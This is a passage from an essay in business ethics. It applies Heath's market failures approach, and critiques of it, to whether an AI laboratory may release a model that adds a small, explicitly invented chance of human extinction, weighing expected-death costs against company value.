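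Part of the ambiguity comes from the word "efficiency". Moriarty (2019) points out in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach* that Heath writes about Pareto efficiency but often means something closer to Kaldor's test of possible compensation. In Moriarty's example, one person's wellbeing rises from 10 to 20 and another's falls from 15 to 14. This change passes Kaldor's test but isn't a Pareto improvement. The full-price reading applies Kaldor's test to the laboratory, and the agreement reading applies Pareto's.

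### A one-in-100,000 risk

Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model that would add a one-in-100,000 chance of human extinction. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the risk any real model adds. It implies 82,000 expected deaths, including 3,400 in the United States. At $10 million per statistical life, the risk costs Americans $34 billion, or $100 each. Assuming a cost of $10 each for people elsewhere adds $79 billion, which brings the full price to about $113 billion.

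Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the American share of the price equals about a year of the company's revenue, and the full price about three and a half years. But revenue was growing quickly, and by the end of July it was running at $65 billion a year. At that rate, the American share would equal about six months of revenue.

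The answer depends on how much the release would add to the laboratory's value after ordinary costs. For simplicity, we assume for now that customers pay what the model is worth to them and that nobody else benefits from it.

| Value of the release to the laboratory | Full price | Agreement | Clean profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | No release | No release | No release |
| $80 billion | No release | No release | No release |
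| $150 billion | Release, keeping $150 billion | Release only if the laboratory pays everyone enough and nobody refuses | Release, keeping $37 billion |

The $80 billion release would pass if the laboratory counted only Americans, but an ideal market would charge for harm to foreigners too.

The readings give different answers for the $150 billion release. On the full-price reading, the laboratory has done its duty once it has compared $150 billion with $113 billion. It may keep all the money, and the nurse bears the risk without compensation. On the clean-profit reading, it may keep only the $37 billion it would have earned if it had paid for the risk. It could give the other $113 billion to the people it endangers or spend it on making AI safer. Burning the money would also satisfy this reading but help nobody, so the reading also needs a rule about where the money goes.

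On the agreement reading, the laboratory must pay people to accept the danger, because they would have no reason to accept it for nothing. Some people would refuse at any price, so if every single person must agree, the laboratory can never release the model. One could soften the reading by asking what a person with ordinary attitudes to risk would accept. The result would match the clean-profit reading, provided the $113 billion goes to the people at risk.

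A company that makes no profit can still have something to give up, because a release can raise the company's value. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but investors expect profits later and valued it at about $2 trillion after its first day of trading. If the release raised that value by a little under 6 percent, shareholders would gain enough to cover the $113 billion, whether or not the company reported a profit that year.

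On all three readings, a laboratory must take cheap precautions. Suppose $5 billion of testing would remove nine-tenths of the risk, cutting its price from $113 billion to about $11 billion. A laboratory that acted as if it paid for the risk would spend the $5 billion to save $102 billion. The tests would also make the $80 billion release acceptable on the full-price and clean-profit readings, because $64 billion would remain after paying for the tests and the remaining risk. Skipping the tests is wrong on every reading, even for a laboratory whose untested model would have passed.

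### Harm that a perfect market allows

Endörfer and Larue (2022) argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach permits severe harm even in perfect markets. In their example, Ann, who has no savings, grows red apples, and Bob grows blue ones. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann loses her only income and starves. Bob gains, but consumers are no better off because blue apples cost so much more. The market is efficient both before and after the change, so Bob has broken none of Heath's rules.

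Heath answers such cases by arguing that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm to the losers. Endörfer and Larue reply that the change in fashion produced no benefits that could outweigh Ann's death. The example is artificial, because new products normally make buyers better off. But it shows that a market can be perfectly efficient while someone in it suffers terribly, and that a firm needs some reason other than efficiency to care about that suffering.

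Extinction risk doesn't reach people through prices, so the as-if test covers it, though not Ann's starvation. But an ideal market could still treat the nurse badly, because the $113 billion price is calculated with her risk valued at a tenth of an American's. If every life counted at the American rate, the price would be $820 billion, and none of the three releases would pass. A laboratory that followed the full-price reading exactly would have less reason to protect poor people than rich ones.

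Heath notes that, in theory, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if people start with the right assets, so a government that cares about equality can redistribute wealth and leave the market alone. Endörfer and Larue object that redistribution makes some people worse off, which undermines the claim that markets benefit everyone. The more serious problem here seems to be that the world's wealth will not be redistributed before the next model is released. The laboratory could choose to value everyone's risk equally, but its reason would be fairness.

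This suggests treating the as-if test as a minimum. McMahon, who proposed a very similar theory in "Morality and the Invisible Hand" (1981), allowed ordinary moral duties such as doing no harm to override efficiency. Cohen and Peterson also treat efficiency as one ethical consideration among several in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019). Heath has said that the rules of efficiency are "pretty much all there is to business ethics", at least for market transactions. That claim is hard to defend for a harm this large, but a firm can reject it and still accept that failing the test is wrong.

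### Prices that only a perfect market reveals

Endörfer and Larue also think the theory is too demanding for firms in real markets. Suppose a firm dumps toxic waste in a river, and this lets it sell more cheaply to customers who live downstream. As with the nail factory's smoke, the efficient amount of pollution may not be zero. To find it, the firm would have to know exactly how much those customers mind the pollution, and only a perfect market would reveal that.

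A firm often doesn't need a precise price for the risk, because precision matters only when the gain and the harm are close. A release worth $20 billion would fail the full-price reading even if the true price of the risk were $23 billion, a fifth of the estimate. The $5 billion of testing would be worth its cost even if the estimate were 20 times too high.

A laboratory also can't see what its models would sell for if every laboratory had to pay for the risk it created. They would all charge more, and customers who valued the models highly would pay. A release worth $80 billion at today's prices might bring in $120 billion at those higher prices, which would be enough to pass the test. But a laboratory that raised its prices alone would lose customers to rivals that ignored the risk. Endörfer and Larue are right that, to apply the test properly, a laboratory has to guess what people would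 pay in a market that doesn't exist.

Heath has offered a less demanding approach, which is to judge individual exchanges instead of the ideal outcome, since every voluntary exchange benefits both sides. Endörfer and Larue reply that this is too lenient, because a monopolist's customers are better off than if they had bought nothing, even though she overcharges them. Moriarty makes the same point about companies that fix prices together. The flaw is worse for an externality, because the approach counts only the benefits to buyers and sellers and leaves out everyone the externality harms. A subscription benefits both the laboratory and the subscriber, while the nurse, who isn't part of the exchange, bears the risk.

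McMahon doubted that his theory could guide real firms, calling it an ideal theory with "only indirect relevance in most actual business situations". Moriarty agrees, as does Steinberg (2017) in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*. Moriarty contrasts McMahon's theory with the work of John Rawls, who tried to describe a just society that real people could build, whereas nobody can build a market with perfect information and no obstacles to trade.

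Safarlou goes further and argues that an impossible standard can't create duties, just as nobody can have a duty to draw a mathematically perfect circle on a whiteboard. On his account, a perfect market requires firms to eliminate their externalities, which they can't do, and Heath has no basis for asking firms only to minimize them. But, as with the nail factory, a perfect market excludes only *unpriced* pollution, so it follows from the model that a factory should pollute only as much as it would if it had to pay. Although a laboratory can't create a perfect market, it can decide not to release an AI model.

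Moriarty's doubt is harder to answer. He borrows a comparison from the economist Amartya Sen, who said that we can tell which of two nearby mountains is taller without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Likewise, we don't need an ideal market to see that a tested model is better than an untested one. The ideal still helps us decide which harms matter. It explains why the laboratory should count the nurse's risk but need not count the sales its rivals lose.

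### When copying one ideal condition makes things worse

Economists have a more technical reason to distrust the as-if test. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956) that if one condition for efficiency fails, meeting all the others may be worse than breaking some of them too. In Moriarty's example, a government subsidises gas, oil and coal, so people use too much of these fuels and too little solar power. Subsidising solar power as well would depart further from the ideal market, but it might do more good than removing one of the other subsidies.

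Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, gives an example involving an externality. For decades, a cartel of oil-producing countries has restricted supply to keep prices high. An ideal market would have no cartel. But the price of oil leaves out the climate damage from burning it, so people burn too much. The cartel's high prices have partly corrected this. Bennett thinks the result would probably have been worse if the producers had refused on ethical grounds to fix prices.

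The same could happen with AI. Suppose an hour of a model's use costs a dominant laboratory $10 to supply and causes $60 of expected damage, and the laboratory charges $40. The ideal price would be $70, which covers both the supply cost and the damage. Under Heath's rules, a firm should not exploit its power over prices. If the laboratory followed that rule alone and charged $10, people would use the dangerous model even more.

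Holding back a release can also increase the risk of extinction. Suppose the laboratory's model would add one in 100,000 to that risk, and a careless rival's would add three in 100,000. If the laboratory releases its model, the rival stays out of the market. If it doesn't, there is an even chance that the rival releases its own, so the average added risk is 1.5 in 100,000. Holding back would therefore cause 41,000 more expected deaths than releasing the model.

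Heath has replied to this kind of objection with a saying taught to medical students, which Bennett quotes: when you hear hoofbeats, think of horses, not zebras. Just as most patients with flu symptoms have flu, most pollution is simply bad. Bennett finds this too optimistic, because the oil industry is not an obscure case.

Heath's reply is stronger for AI releases than it looks. The example assumed that the laboratory's release was certain to keep the rival out, but AI companies usually release competing models one after another. Suppose a release only lowers the rival's chance of going ahead from 50 to 40 percent. The average added risk is then 2.2 in 100,000 with the release and 1.5 without it. Releasing makes the world safer only if it lowers the rival's chance by more than 33 percentage points. If several laboratories each justify a release by claiming to be the safest, at most one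 of them is right.

The clean-profit reading offers a way to check a laboratory's claim that it releases a model only to keep a worse one off the market. If the claim is sincere, the laboratory can still give up the profit that comes from the unpriced risk. If it says it needs the money to stay ahead, which could be true, it can show that it spends the money on making its models safer. The possibility that a rival would do worse does not excuse skipping the $5 billion of testing.

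Moriarty sees two ways to repair Heath's theory. Firms could aim for the most efficient outcome in the real world, which requires the laboratory to predict its rivals' behaviour, as in the example. Or they could follow the rules of a perfect market even when this makes things worse, but then efficiency no longer justifies the rules. A sensible compromise for AI is to follow the rule unless there is good evidence for an exception. Before releasing a model that fails the full-price reading, a laboratory should have to show that its rivals would respond strongly enough to make releasing the model safer than withholding it.

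Heath also thinks that if all of a firm's competitors exploit a loophole, the pressure may excuse the firm from blame for exploiting it too, though doing so is still wrong. This is reasonable for a small manufacturer that would otherwise go bankrupt, but much less so when the expected death toll is 82,000, particularly if the firm could survive a delay.

### Odds that nobody knows

The case so far has assumed that the laboratory knows the risk is one in 100,000. In a perfect market, buyers and sellers have the same information, but they can't share knowledge that nobody has. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Andrew Leigh classes catastrophic risk as Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can state the probabilities as an insurer would.

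Suppose the laboratory's staff think there is a 90 percent chance that the model adds only one in 10 million to the risk of extinction, a 9 percent chance that it adds one in 100,000, and a 1 percent chance that it adds one in 1,000. The average added risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, which puts the price at $124 billion. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the 1 percent chance that the model is very dangerous. The market would allow a release worth $150 billion. But if the staff thought the chance that the model is very dangerous was 2 percent, the price would be $236 billion and the market would not allow the release.

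A laboratory could not determine from the evidence available today whether that chance is 1 or 2 percent. The decision depends on the judgement of people whose shares will rise if they choose the lower figure. A laboratory as cautious as Lashkari's planner would act on the worst figure, one in 1,000, which would make the price $11.3 trillion. It would release almost nothing until it could rule that figure out.

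The clean-profit reading has the same problem, since the profit a firm must refuse depends on the price of the risk. The agreement reading avoids it in principle, because each person could judge the danger for herself. But a firm that only imagines what people would have agreed to must also estimate how great they would have believed the danger to be.

Mejia and Mass admire Heath's 2023 book, *Ethics for Capitalists*, but think managers would struggle to apply his theory, because recognising a morally objectionable market failure takes training in economics, political theory and moral philosophy that very few business people have. This seems too pessimistic for ordinary cases, since a factory manager can tell that dumping waste is wrong without that training. For extinction risk, training wouldn't help, because nobody knows the facts.

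The as-if test still settles some cases. Going ahead with the $20 billion release without the tests fails the as-if test on either set of beliefs about the worst case, so the laboratory should run the tests. For a close decision about a large release, the as-if test identifies what the laboratory would need to know, but it can't settle the decision.

### Consent, public rules or shutting down

One alternative is to forbid anyone from endangering other people without their consent, however large the gains. Endörfer and Larue propose a milder version. They would let firms make any deal that benefits both sides, as long as the firms don't discriminate or exploit market failures that foreseeably put severe burdens on third parties. They object to externalities because these make people worse off without compensation or consent, not because they are inefficient. On their view, workers might reasonably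 accept some harmless air pollution from a steel mill that offers them good jobs, even if the amount isn't efficient.

For the one-in-100,000 release, the proposal's answer depends on whether the burden is severe. The risk is small, about what an average American faces on the road in five weeks, but if the catastrophe happens, no burden could be more severe. The answer therefore depends on whether consent should be judged before or after the outcome is known, which Endörfer and Larue leave open.

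A strict right to refuse risk would treat the nurse and an American alike without requiring a price. But it would also forbid ordinary traffic, and Nozick found no principled threshold of risk at which the right could begin. Heath deliberately avoided this kind of argument. According to a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doesn't base his rules for business on rights or fairness, because he wanted rules that people could accept without first agreeing about either.

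Firms could also seek binding public rules. Milton Friedman argued against corporate social responsibility because a manager who pursues social goals is acting like a civil servant, and the public should choose its civil servants through a political process. He concluded that managers should leave social goals alone. Bennett uses the same argument to conclude that managers should look for democratic guidance, from public debate as well as from legislators, wherever their ethical duties are unclear. A company shouldn't, for example, decide privately for eight billion people whether to treat a 1 percent chance of disaster as 2 percent.

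Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give a further reason for common rules in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argue that market pressure, liability and regulation seem to give AI companies weaker incentives to be responsible than they give other companies, and that competition to develop faster could weaken these incentives further. If the companies would prefer to take less risk, they face a problem that none can solve alone. A rule that bound every company would also answer much of the second-best objection, because the careless rival would have to hold back too.

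Heath's rules forbid firms to oppose regulation that corrects market failures, but they don't require firms to ask for it. A duty to ask seems justified for AI laboratories, since a laboratory acting alone can neither charge the right price nor stop its rivals from undercutting it. But asking takes little effort and can benefit the company that asks. Hindustan Times notes that some people see Dario Amodei's call for strict regulation as an attempt to hold back open-weight models, which compete with the closed models that companies like his sell. A laboratory could ask legislators for rules and still release the untested $20 billion model in the meantime, and laws passed in Washington would give the nurse no say.

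In *The Big Whine*, published in The National Memo, the economist Dean Baker argues that AI executives who believe what they say about catastrophe should shut their companies down, even if this means they are no longer absurdly rich. He compares these companies with a fertilizer maker that discovers its product is a carcinogen that could kill millions of people, and says we would expect that firm to warn its customers and close.

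Baker is right about the fertilizer under all three readings, because a million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion, which no fertilizer company could pay. Whether he is right about an AI company depends on how much danger the company thinks it adds. Closing a company worth $2 trillion would cost its owners $2 trillion, which equals the price of a one-in-5,600 chance of extinction. Customers and everyone else would also lose something. If the owners kept only 2 percent of the value the company created, as Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, the total loss would be $100 trillion and the break-even risk would be about one in 110. Even on these figures, which are generous to the company, a chief executive who thinks his company adds a percentage point to the chance of extinction should close it.

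The usual reply, which Miller makes in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, is that competitors will take the place of a company that slows down or closes. This does distinguish AI from the fertilizer case, in which each company that closes removes the poison it was selling. But the reply is a claim about how much risk the company adds, so it is subject to the same test. An executive who relies on it has to believe that closing would change very little and also that his company's work is important enough to be worth $2 trillion.

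Baker doubts that the warnings are sincere. He thinks a nuclear war started by President Trump is more likely than AI to cause extinction, and he suspects that the companies want to impress investors, win subsidies and escape liability for smaller disasters. If he is right that the warnings are partly advertising, the companies are breaking another of Heath's rules, which is to reduce the gap in information between a firm and the people it deals with. A company could also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous but that its own models add little to the danger. Before each release, it could show this by publishing its estimate of the added risk and the supporting evidence.
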